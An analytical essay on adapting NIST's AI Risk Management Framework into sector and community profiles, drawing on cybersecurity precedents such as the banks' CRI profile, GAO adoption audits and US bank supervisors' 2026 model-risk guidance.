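# Turning AI risk principles into sector profiles, and where meaning is lost

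## What a profile is, and what it means for one to lose meaning

An AI risk profile is a version of a general risk-management framework adapted to one sector, technology or use. Governments and standards bodies write frameworks broadly so that a bank, a hospital and an electricity company can all use the same text. As a result, a framework describes what should be true of an AI system and the organisation that runs it, but mostly doesn't specify who has to do what, or how anyone would know that they had done it. Profile writers try to add some of this detail. The main American framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

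Take the principle that AI systems should be safe. NIST, borrowing from an international standard, counts a system as safe if it does not, under defined conditions, put life, health, property or the environment in danger. Nobody can audit that as it stands, so NIST breaks its principles down into numbered outcomes called subcategories. One of them, MANAGE 2.4, concerns the means of switching a system off. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to recommend which power lines to open and close during a storm. The route from the principle to a piece of paper might look like this (the last four rows are an invention for the sake of the example):

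| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should be safe. |
| Framework outcome | MANAGE 2.4: people have the means, and know their responsibilities, to override, disconnect or switch off a system whose behaviour does not fit its intended use. |
| Profile | In control rooms this outcome has top priority. Intended use never includes cutting off a hospital. |
| Control objective | The operator on duty can take the AI system out of switching decisions within one minute and carry on by hand. |
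| Control | The shift supervisor runs a disconnection drill every quarter. |
| Evidence | A dated log of each drill, with the time each operator took. |

An assessor could check the last row in an afternoon, which is the purpose of making the requirement more specific, but some of its meaning has been lost. MANAGE 2.4 is about systems that misbehave. The log shows that operators can disconnect the system when a supervisor tells them to, but not that anyone would notice it misbehaving. The reference to the hospital is also lost, since it appears in the profile but in no row below it.

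### The framework underneath

NIST sorts its outcomes under four functions. GOVERN covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. MAP covers context: what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring. MANAGE covers what to do about the risks found through mapping and measuring, including whether to go ahead with the system. The functions divide into 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories: 19 under GOVERN, 18 under MAP, 22 under MEASURE and 13 under MANAGE.

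Alongside the functions NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. It should be

- valid and reliable, which means that it does the job it is meant for and keeps doing it,
- safe, in the sense given above,
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens,
- accountable and transparent, so that people can find out about the system and its outputs,
- explainable and interpretable, so that they can tell how it reached an output and what the output means,
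- protective of privacy, and
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check.

MEASURE links the list to the functions, because its subcategories 2.5 to 2.11 cover the seven characteristics one at a time. Under MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, the organisation should regularly evaluate safety risks and demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. The system should also be able to fail safely, especially when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. MANAGE 2.4 therefore covers only part of "safe", since a company could pass every disconnection drill with a system that gives dangerous advice in a storm worse than any in its training data.

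NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect how fairly it treats people. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it.

All of this is voluntary. Organisations may choose which subcategories to use and work through the functions in almost any order. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk an organisation will accept in pursuing its aims. Organisations should follow their sector's existing rules on tolerance, or define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves if there are none. NIST concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings where questions about tolerance remain open.

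The subcategory MAP 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It specifies no actor, deadline or level of risk. Most of the 72 subcategories are written this way, with exceptions such as GOVERN 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. Whoever applies the others has to decide who should act, and that is a decision NIST did not make.

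### Profiles, playbooks, crosswalks and controls

NIST uses "profile" for several things. *AI RMF Profiles* defines a use-case profile as an implementation of the framework's functions and their subdivisions "for a specific setting or application", reflecting the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Its examples are a hiring profile and a fair housing profile. Temporal profiles describe AI risk management at a given time. A Current Profile records how an organisation or sector manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile records the outcomes it wants. Comparing the two shows what work is needed. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or activities that many sectors share, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement.

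The first definition is ambiguous about whose risk tolerance counts. A use-case profile is based on the risk tolerance of "the Framework user", which sounds like one organisation. But NIST also expects profiles to show how to manage risk across a whole sector, whose users have different tolerances. Anyone writing a profile for the electricity sector must either choose one tolerance for everyone or leave it unspecified, and NIST prescribes no template for them to follow.

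A playbook is a different kind of document. The NIST AI RMF Playbook suggests actions for every subcategory, and organisations may use as many or as few as they like. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". One group of suggestions, on responding to risk, includes following the sector's existing standards on risk tolerance and giving priority to risks that involve physical safety. These suggestions are closer to practice than a subcategory is, but the electricity company still has to work out what giving priority would involve.

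A crosswalk is a table that shows how the elements of one document relate to those of another. For example, it might show that a clause in an international standard covers the same subject as MAP 1.5. A control is a specific measure that someone carries out and an assessor can check, like the quarterly drill. The AI RMF contains no catalogue of controls, though under MAP 4.2 organisations should identify and document their internal risk controls. In cybersecurity, NIST likewise keeps its draft profile for AI and its control overlays for AI systems in separate documents.

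These documents can be told apart by what would count as violating them. Nobody can violate the Playbook, because all of it is optional. A crosswalk can be wrong, but it contains no requirements to disobey. A supervisor who skips the drill has clearly failed to carry out a control. Profiles are harder to classify, because some read like playbooks, others are close to lists of controls, and readers can't tell which kind they have from the title.

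### When a profile loses meaning

A profile has lost meaning if there is at least one case where the original text calls for an action and the profile does not. Because the AI RMF is voluntary, "calls for" here refers to what an organisation should do once it has chosen to follow the text.

A profile loses meaning if the AI RMF calls for action in even one case where the profile does not. Suppose the electricity profile replaces MEASURE 2.6 with a requirement that the system be 95% accurate on last winter's storms. If a storm then arrives that is unlike any of those, NIST's text still calls for a system that fails safely in conditions it can't handle. The profile calls for nothing more, because the system has already passed its accuracy test. A profile could reword every sentence of the AI RMF without losing meaning, provided that it still called for action wherever the original did. A profile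 that requires more than NIST does may have other faults, but it has not lost meaning either.

The test works less well where the original is vague. MEASURE 2.6 requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, so what it requires of the same system differs between companies with different tolerances. A profile can set a figure for that tolerance without losing meaning, because NIST left the figure open. But meaning is lost if the figure is so lax that nobody could call it reasonable, because NIST asked for a reasonable tolerance.

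Loss takes at least five forms:

- *Omission.* The profile has no entry for MANAGE 2.4, so nobody needs to be able to switch the system off.
- *Narrowing.* The profile keeps the word "safe" but defines it as causing no injury to staff, which leaves out the public, property and the environment.
- *Substitution of a proxy.* The profile asks for a score on an accuracy test in place of evidence that the system is safe.
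- *Weakening of force.* NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease" when the risk is unacceptable, and the profile asks companies to "consider" a pause.
- *Transfer of a duty to someone who cannot perform it.* The profile makes the electricity company answerable for the quality of training data that only the model's developer has seen.

This classification is not NIST's, but the agency anticipated some of these problems. It cautions that risk measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and that people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways, which is how a proxy causes harm. On duties, NIST observes that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other parts. Developers often do not know how customers will use the system, and customers may never learn how the developer measured its risks. A sector profile seems especially prone to misplacing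 duties for this reason. It is written for the firms in the sector, which usually do not include the company that trained the model, so its writers can assign duties only to those firms.

The forms also differ in how easily a reader can catch them. A reader can find omission and weakening by comparing the two texts side by side, but has to check the definitions to find a narrowing. A proxy or a misplaced duty is harder to catch because it can look like an improvement. For example, "95% accurate" is more definite than "safe", and "the company shall verify the training data" is firmer than anything in the AI RMF. To see what is wrong, the reader has to know the system or the contract with the vendor.

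### The changes a profile is supposed to make

A profile has to change the AI RMF to be useful, so change is not in itself a fault. NIST wrote the framework to be "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic", and says that some of the seven characteristics will matter more than others in any given setting. It also accepts that a system with low risk in its context may deserve lower priority. Somebody has to select and rank, and it makes sense for people who know the sector to do this once so that each firm doesn't have to do it alone.

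Under this test, a profile can drop a line without losing meaning if that line would never have called for action in the cases the profile covers. For example, MEASURE 2.2 requires that evaluations involving human subjects meet the rules that protect those subjects. A profile that covers only systems that predict when transformers will wear out can drop MEASURE 2.2 without loss if no evaluation of such a system involves human subjects. Dropping it from a hiring profile would lose a good deal of meaning, because evaluations of hiring systems can involve human subjects.

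Deliberate losses are harder to judge. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. Writers of a profile for very small electricity companies might leave this out because they decide their readers have no such people and cannot afford to hire them. That is a loss of meaning by the test, but it may still be the right decision, provided the writers made it knowingly and readers can find out about it. NIST has a model for this in MEASURE 1.1, under which organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A profile could include a similar list of each dropped or softened outcome and the reason for it, though nothing in NIST's account of profiles requires one.

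### Where things stand in late 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, the text that profile writers adapt, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It will update the Playbook only after that. As background, the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. GOVERN 3, the category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, is an obvious candidate for removal, as is the demand for demographic diversity in MAP 1.2. It is unclear how much else will change, and no draft of the revised framework had appeared by early December 2026.

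Profile writers have not been able to wait for the revision. NIST itself published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026, while the revision was pending, it released a concept note for another on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Profiles refer to subcategories by number, so if NIST deletes or renumbers any, the references in existing profiles will point to the wrong outcome or to none. NIST numbers its versions, with a new first digit for a major revision and a new decimal for a minor one, so readers can tell when a profile is out of date if it states which version it adapts.

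On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST announced that it was updating its communications accordingly. Its information technology laboratory now has an "SI Program", although the contact address on the program's page is still that of the "AI RMF Team". In November NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". The new term also appears in sector documents such as OCC (2026), in which the regulator of US national banks gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of SI. Usage elsewhere is mixed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use at several departments,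 and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

For now, the new name hardly changes what any of these documents call for. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order takes its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves earlier documents as they were, so the AI RMF 1.0 keeps both its name and its scope. But the statutory definition differs slightly from NIST's. It covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions, while the AI RMF doesn't require the objectives to be human-defined and lists those outputs only as examples. Most readers would treat the two as equivalent, but someone who wanted to exempt a system could argue that, because it sets its own intermediate goals or mainly writes software,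 it falls under NIST's definition and not the statute's. A profile writer who adopts "SI" along with the order's definition therefore risks slightly narrowing the profile's scope.

The ordinary sense of the word is probably the bigger problem. In the technology industry "superintelligence" means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, so a bank manager might reasonably assume that a profile for "SI" doesn't apply to the bank's credit-scoring model. Wiley Rein also expects friction if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes, which crosswalks have to connect. The definition may also change. Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal one. If Congress enacts a definition that covers fewer systems than the present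 one, a profile written for "SI" will cover fewer systems than the framework it came from, even if the text of both stays the same.

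## How cybersecurity turned one framework into sector profiles

The AI RMF took much of its structure, including the profile, from NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). President Obama ordered the CSF in February 2013 to protect critical infrastructure such as banks, pipelines and power grids. NIST published the first version a year later, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Industries have had more than ten years to adapt the CSF, and auditors have had time to examine the results.

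The current version, CSF 2.0, looks a lot like the AI RMF. NIST (2024) divides it into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), 22 categories and 106 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. For example, under PR.DS-11 an organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data. Each organisation decides how to reach an outcome and who should be responsible. The CSF is also voluntary, unless a government makes it compulsory, as the United States has for its own agencies.

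### From a current profile to a ranked plan

NIST suggests five steps for writing and using a profile. The organisation decides what the profile will cover, gathers its policies and requirements, and writes down where it stands (the current profile) and where it wants to be (the target profile). It then plans how to close the gaps between the two, carries out the plan and updates the profile. An organisation can keep several profiles, such as one for the whole business and one for ransomware attacks on its financial systems.

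A small electricity company might start like this. The outcomes come from CSF 2.0 and the rest is invented:

| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.DS-11: create, protect, maintain and test backups | Nightly backups that nobody has ever restored | A test restoration every quarter | No tests | 1 |
| ID.AM-01: keep inventories of hardware | A list of office computers | A list that includes the controllers in substations | Substations missing | 2 |
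| DE.CM-06: monitor what outside service providers do | A vendor logs in remotely and leaves no record | A record of every session, with a weekly review | No records | 3 |

The company puts backups first because a test costs little, while a failed restoration could leave the control room without software for days. Vendor monitoring comes last because it would require renegotiating a contract. Another company might reasonably reverse the order. In a guide to these organisational profiles, NIST (2024) describes prioritisation as their defining feature. It also recommends that every item in the plan have an owner, a deadline and resources, so the plan includes names and dates that the outcomes don't specify.

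The guide includes a worked example for PR.PS-01, which covers how an organisation configures its systems. The fictional organisation has a written policy, but its staff don't follow it consistently, so it rates itself three out of five. In the target profile, each division sets a standard configuration, software raises a ticket whenever a system departs from it, and designated people approve or refuse every change. NIST lists the numbers of matching controls from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, beside the goals. These include CM-2 for standard configurations and CM-3 for approving changes. The profile's writer therefore doesn't have to invent the controls, although some contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, that the organisation must fill in.

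A weakness of this method is that the organisation sets its own target. If the electricity company's target for PR.DS-11 were only "nightly backups", it would have no gap to close, even though the CSF outcome includes testing them. To detect that loss of meaning, someone has to compare the target with the CSF itself, and NIST does tell organisations to consult the original outcomes when they look for gaps. But NIST also says that a risk above the organisation's tolerance may lead it to update the plan, the profile or the statement of tolerance. Raising the tolerance may be sensible if the old figure was unrealistic, but it removes the excess from the records without reducing the risk.

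Alongside profiles, the CSF has four tiers that describe how rigorously an organisation manages cyber risk: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. For example, a Tier 1 organisation is mostly unaware of the risks from its suppliers, while a Tier 2 organisation knows about them but responds inconsistently. A Tier 3 organisation uses formal measures such as written agreements, and a Tier 4 organisation acts on information in near real time. NIST encourages organisations to move up when their risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost, but it doesn't expect everyone to reach Tier 4.

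### One profile for many organisations

The AI RMF's ambiguity about whose risk tolerance counts probably comes from the older definition of a profile in NIST's *Examples of Framework Profiles*. Like the AI RMF, that definition ties a profile to the risk tolerance of "the organization" but also says the profile should fit the sector's goals.

CSF 2.0 deals with this by using two terms. An organisational profile describes one organisation. A community profile is a baseline of outcomes that a group publishes for many organisations with something in common, such as a sector, a technology or a type of threat. NIST's *A Guide to Creating Community Profiles* explains that communities had been writing such documents since 2014 and that the new term distinguishes them from the profiles that organisations keep private. The AI RMF came out a year before CSF 2.0 and does not make this distinction.

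A company can copy a community profile into its own target profile, then change the priorities and add outcomes. This lets the sector agree on a baseline while each company keeps its own risk tolerance. But the sector group and then the company each adapt the text, and meaning can be lost at either step. The sector group might leave out the testing of backups, or it might include the requirement and a company might rank it so low that nobody does it. An assessor who compares the company's profile with the sector's would catch only the company's change.

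### The banks' profile

Banks wrote a community profile because they already had too many requirements, with several supervisors asking about the same topics in different words. Slides from CEMLA (2019), a regional association of central banks in Latin America, illustrate the problem with Bruegel's painting of the Tower of Babel and the solution with the Rosetta Stone. The profile maps overlapping supervisory texts to the CSF subcategories on the same topic and provides common statements to stand in for those texts.

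The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, published the result. It contained 277 "diagnostic statements" that a firm uses to assess itself, according to *The CRI Coalition*, an interview from DTCC, a company that settles securities trades. A bank could use one set of answers to demonstrate compliance to several supervisors, and supervisors could compare banks of similar importance. *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0*, from the law firm Manatt, reports that the council hoped to cut compliance work by between 49 and 73 percent, depending on the size of the bank. This was what the profile's own sponsors expected at launch, and it covered only workload, not whether banks would become more secure.

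Some of the saving came from giving smaller firms fewer statements to respond to. According to CrossCountry Consulting's *Benefits and Uses of the FSSCC Cybersecurity Profile*, a firm first answers nine questions about how far the effects of a cyber incident there would spread. The answers place it in one of four tiers of impact: national or international, subnational, sector, or local. Firms in Tier 1 respond to all 277 statements, while firms in the lower tiers respond to a list tailored to their smaller impact.

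The banks' profile assigns tiers by how much damage a firm's failure would do to others, and Tier 4 has the least demanding list. CSF tiers instead describe how well an organisation manages risk, and Tier 4 is the most rigorous. Matching the two by number in a crosswalk would pair small local banks with the most sophisticated security programmes in the country.

The profile now belongs to the Cyber Risk Institute. According to FS-ISAC's *The CRI Profile*, the institute's founder, Joshua Magri, had been the profile's principal architect while working at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks. The profile has since grown, and *Using the CRI Profile, Complete Guide for Banks and Credit Unions*, from the software vendor SaltyCloud, gives a count of 318 statements, which condense more than 2,500 regulations, guidelines and standards. The US Treasury gives 208 statements as the baseline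 for a financial institution. This corresponds to Tier 4, the tier for the smallest firms, which therefore skip about a third of the list.

It is possible to condense 2,500 texts into 318 statements without losing meaning. Suppose eight supervisors have rules on backups and one of them requires a test every month. A combined statement preserves all eight rules only if it requires action whenever any of them does, so it must include the monthly test. If it reflected only the average rule, a bank could honestly report full compliance and still break the strictest one.

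The profile also splits outcomes into separate statements. Under the CSF's GOVERN outcome GV.OC-03, an organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements on cybersecurity, including those on privacy and civil liberties. The banks' profile has at least two statements for this outcome. GV.OC-03.01 requires the firm to keep its strategy and policies consistent with all its obligations and to assign responsibility for compliance unambiguously. GV.OC-03.02 requires a documented policy on customers' privacy, approved by a designated officer or the governing body. An assessor can check the second statement more easily, but it covers only customers' privacy. Together the two can preserve the original outcome's meaning, though a firm that kept only the second would narrow it.

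The profile took years to win official backing, and there is still little evidence that supervisors accept it. Treasury officials told GAO for its 2022 report that the profile's authors were still asking regulators to recognise or adopt it. The officials believed recognition could greatly increase the number of firms using the framework, because financial firms concentrate on whatever regulators require. By August 2026 the Treasury was using the profile as a foundation for its own guidance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026) sets out voluntary goals for firms that supply banks, and describes Tier 4 of the profile as reflecting what the law on customer data already requires of financial institutions. It disclaims any endorsement of particular profiles and creates no new supervisory expectation. The Treasury sent the goals to a committee of financial regulators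 only "for their awareness", which does not show that any supervisor will accept a bank's answers under the profile in place of answers to its own questions.

The Treasury arranged the goals in levels, starting with 81 general goals for all critical infrastructure. A supplier that handles no sensitive data and performs no critical function has 113 goals, and one that does either has 167. A financial institution has 208.

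The Treasury says it drew the suppliers' goals exclusively from Tier 4 of the banks' profile. Yet its table lists 16 detection goals for the more demanding level of supplier and only 14 for a financial institution, which is impossible if the first set comes entirely from the second. The separate figures for a financial institution also add up to 198, not the printed total of 208. These may be mere slips in the table, but a reader can find some errors in a translation just by counting.

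### How the energy sector did it

Energy companies kept their own tool, the Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), which organisations use to measure how developed their security practices are. The department maps C2M2 to the CSF so companies can keep using a familiar tool, but the connection to the CSF is only as good as the mapping. When the department released version 2.0 in July 2021, the existing mapping covered version 1.1, and GAO found that the department was still updating it.

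The department also polled cybersecurity experts at energy companies. Of those who answered, 59 percent said they had implemented both the C2M2 and the CSF, 23 percent only the C2M2 and 12 percent only the CSF. Whether the 23 percent were in effect following the CSF depends on how faithful the mapping between the two frameworks is. A bank that uses its sector's profile at least works through the CSF's functions.

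### What auditors could measure

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives nine agencies the job of helping them. GAO has repeatedly asked these agencies how many organisations use the CSF and whether it has made them more secure. In 2018 it found that 12 sectors had taken steps to promote the framework, including writing guidance where they thought it necessary, but that none of the 16 sectors' coordinating councils had any measure of how widely organisations had adopted it. By November 2021 GAO counted:

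| What the agencies had tried to find out | Found out | Taken first steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether organisations in the sector had adopted the CSF | 3 sectors | 4 sectors | 9 sectors |
| Whether using it had led to improvements | 2 sectors | 3 sectors | 11 sectors |

Even the three sectors that could report adoption measured different things. Officials for government facilities used federal agencies' own risk reports, which showed 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. Defence officials counted contracts. For water, the Environmental Protection Agency offered free assessments to 264 utilities and found that 146 had adopted the framework.

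The best evidence of improvement in GAO's report comes from the 146 water utilities. They first reported carrying out 38 percent of the activities the assessment covered, then 50 percent after two follow-up assessments. GAO correctly describes this as an increase of about 32 percent, although the rise of 12 percentage points gives a better idea of how much remained undone. The utilities volunteered, received help and reported their own progress, and there was no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the framework. The figures count security activities, so they don't show whether attackers succeeded less often.

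Agencies responsible for other sectors had trouble getting answers. The Department of Homeland Security surveyed small and medium-sized technology businesses and received 100 responses, 63 of them from businesses that used the CSF. Some respondents also belonged to other sectors, but none of the department's eight sectors had more than 40 respondents, although each contains thousands of businesses. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations and received too few replies to use. Treasury officials pointed out that they had no power to make banks answer.

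ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that GAO studied 12 organisations that had voluntarily adopted the CSF, and that they described benefits such as identifying risks and standardising guidelines. However, organisations that choose a framework and keep using it are likely to think well of it, and we can't infer from these 12 what organisations that tried it and gave up thought.

### What a contract clause proves

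The defence sector's figure looked the most impressive, at about 95 percent. It was the share of Defense Department contracts in June 2020, excluding those for ordinary commercial products, that contained a cybersecurity clause. The clause obliges contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. The department had mapped those requirements to the functions of the CSF, and GAO accepted the contract figures as a way to determine the sector's adoption of the framework.

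A clause in a contract shows that the department required something, but not that the contractor did it. A contractor could sign the clause, leave half the requirements unmet and still contribute to the 95 percent. In July 2019 the department's inspector general had reported that the department did not always consistently track whether contractors were following the rules.

The department has since moved towards checking compliance. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme includes a process for verifying that a company has sufficient safeguards in place as a condition of winning a contract. The department has also used an assessment centre to examine how contractors implement SP 800-171, but as of GAO's 2022 report it had not determined whether the centre's assessments could show improvement across the sector. Making the requirement binding had given it more force, but the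 department still needed evidence that companies were complying.

### What the AI RMF copied and left out

NIST originally planned to copy more of the CSF. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed an AI framework with a core, profiles and implementation tiers, and noted the similarity to the CSF. The tiers were meant to help organisations judge whether they had adequate processes and resources, including engineers with the right expertise, to manage AI risk.

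The tiers were gone by the first full draft in March 2022. A copy of that draft among the comments from the consultancy Avanade includes a note that NIST might add them later if stakeholders thought they would help. Version 1.0 has only the core and the profiles. GOVERN 1.3 calls for a process to decide how much risk management an organisation needs, but it bases the decision on the organisation's own risk tolerance. A sector that wants a common scale for rating how organisations manage AI risk therefore has to design its own. An electricity company and its regulator, for example, have no NIST scale for rating the company's handling of AI risk as repeatable but not yet adaptive.

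Tiers like the banks' would also need care. Sorting firms by the damage their failure would do makes sense when firms fail separately, but hundreds of small banks might rent the same AI model from one vendor, and a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day. Each would be in the lowest tier, with the shortest list of requirements.

AI profile writers also lack a catalogue of controls like the one that made CSF profiles practical. That catalogue, SP 800-53, had reached its fourth revision in April 2013, ten months before NIST published the CSF, so people who wrote CSF profiles could refer to controls that security staff already knew. For AI, the framework came first. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 and three years later was still working on overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems. Those overlays address only security, which is one part of what the AI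 RMF covers.

Security specialists also largely agree on what they are protecting. The CSF's data outcomes, for example, are about keeping data confidential, intact and available. But an AI system, such as the one that recommends switching power lines in a storm, can do harm even when nobody has attacked it and every setting is as the company approved. Cybersecurity has met a similar problem in privacy, where an organisation can embarrass people or discriminate against them through ordinary, authorised use of their data. NIST covers those harms in a separate privacy framework that organisations can use with the CSF. The AI RMF covers security, privacy, safety and fairness together, and one profile may have to deal with them all.

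AI risk is also harder to measure. In NIST's configuration example, software can raise a ticket automatically because there is an approved state to compare the system with. An AI model's performance can deteriorate as the world changes, even if the model stays exactly as approved. NIST says in the AI RMF that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. It adds that standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped and that it can be difficult to decide what to test. A company can still write a current and a target profile, but a score of "three out of five" for fairness will be much harder to defend than the same score for configuration.

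The banks' method of combining overlapping requirements looks easier to transfer, and the financial sector has since produced its own AI framework. But according to the GAO reports, agencies struggled to measure adoption and improvement even in cybersecurity, which has established controls. There is little reason to expect AI profiles to do better unless their writers decide at the start what data to collect and who must supply it.

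### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has also begun to apply the CSF itself to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile and numbered NIST IR 8596, is a community profile for a technology rather than a sector, and it follows the outcomes of CSF 2.0. NIST released it as a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and divides the subject into three focus areas:

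- *Secure* covers the protection of AI systems that an organisation uses. Examples in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* include power grids that use AI to balance loads and companies that use it for first contact with customers.
- *Defend* covers the use of AI to improve an organisation's own cyber defences.
- *Thwart* covers resistance to attackers who use AI.

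The areas overlap. An electricity company that uses AI to look for intruders on its network is working on Defend, but it also has to keep intruders from tampering with that AI, which belongs under Secure.

No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST's announcement refers to the "next and final version", but the draft's abstract says the comments will inform an "initial public draft". If the abstract is right, there will probably be another round of comments before the text is final.

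The Cyber AI Profile is a profile of the CSF, not the AI RMF, so it covers only cybersecurity risk. Under Secure, the electricity company would protect its storm-switching system from tampering. Whether the system's advice is safe falls mostly under the AI RMF. A company that adopted the profile as its whole AI programme could meet every outcome in it and still have nobody responsible for whether its AI system's advice is safe.

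## Deciding what the profile covers

Limiting the Cyber AI Profile to cybersecurity was a legitimate choice. Before adapting any outcomes, anyone who writes a profile has to make similar choices about which AI systems it covers, which people and organisations it addresses, whose harm counts, and which risks it lists.

A profile can have a narrow scope without losing meaning. If the electricity profile covers only systems that control physical equipment, the AI RMF's recommendations still apply to the company's hiring software, and the company can consult them directly. As with the Cyber AI Profile, problems arise when readers assume that a partial text covers all their duties. A good scope statement therefore names what the profile excludes and what applies there instead.

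The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives writers a short outline to follow. It tells them to describe the system, its main capabilities and the conditions in which people will use it, but suggests only that they "consider" clarifying what is out of scope. Firmer wording would have been better, since readers can't tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight unless the writers say which it is.

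### Which systems

A profile that covers every AI system will include ones nobody has thought of yet, but its requirements have to be vague enough to suit them all. A narrower profile can be more specific. If the definition of an AI system is too wide, staff spend their time listing spreadsheets, and if it is too narrow, it may leave out a firm's riskiest system.

US bank supervisors chose a narrow definition of "model" in April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance on models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve issued the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It does a similar job to an AI RMF profile for one sector, though it isn't one. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial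 theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They leave out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces things like text and code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own.

The agencies' stated reason for excluding these kinds of AI is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This has some merit, because one method in SR 26-2, comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, works well for predicted defaults but badly for a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions. But much of the rest would apply without difficulty, including a clear statement of purpose, challenge by independent experts and monitoring after launch. The agencies could have kept those principles for generative AI and excluded only the methods that don't fit.

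Their definition also separates systems that banks use together. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes an income figure to a conventional credit-scoring model. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model and the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that produces one of those inputs. A validator could test the scoring model on clean income figures and pass it, while the system-in-use (the models together with the workflow, people and authority around them) turned people down because the language model misread their payslips.

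The technique a system uses is a poor guide to its risk. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Such an agent would probably fall outside SR 26-2 both because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent. In its November 2026 framework for examiners, the OCC suggests classifying systems by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives them and how closely people oversee them.

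### What applies to the excluded systems

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the exclusion does not exempt generative and agentic AI from supervision. General expectations for risk management and governance still apply, and under the footnote in SR 26-2, banks should let their own practices guide their choice of controls. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same view in May, as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these systems, but also called for assessing whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future".

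The excluded systems lack a shared description of good practice, but the exclusion removed no enforceable duty, because SR 26-2 has none. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

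More specific material has since appeared, in pieces:

- In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance. A request for information asks the public for comments and sets no rules. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) read the promise as a sign that formal guidance would follow. In July the request was still only a plan in CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and none seems to have come out by early December.
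- By June examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.
- In September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, as Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.
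- In November came the OCC's framework, which is aimed mainly at the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no new expectations for banks.

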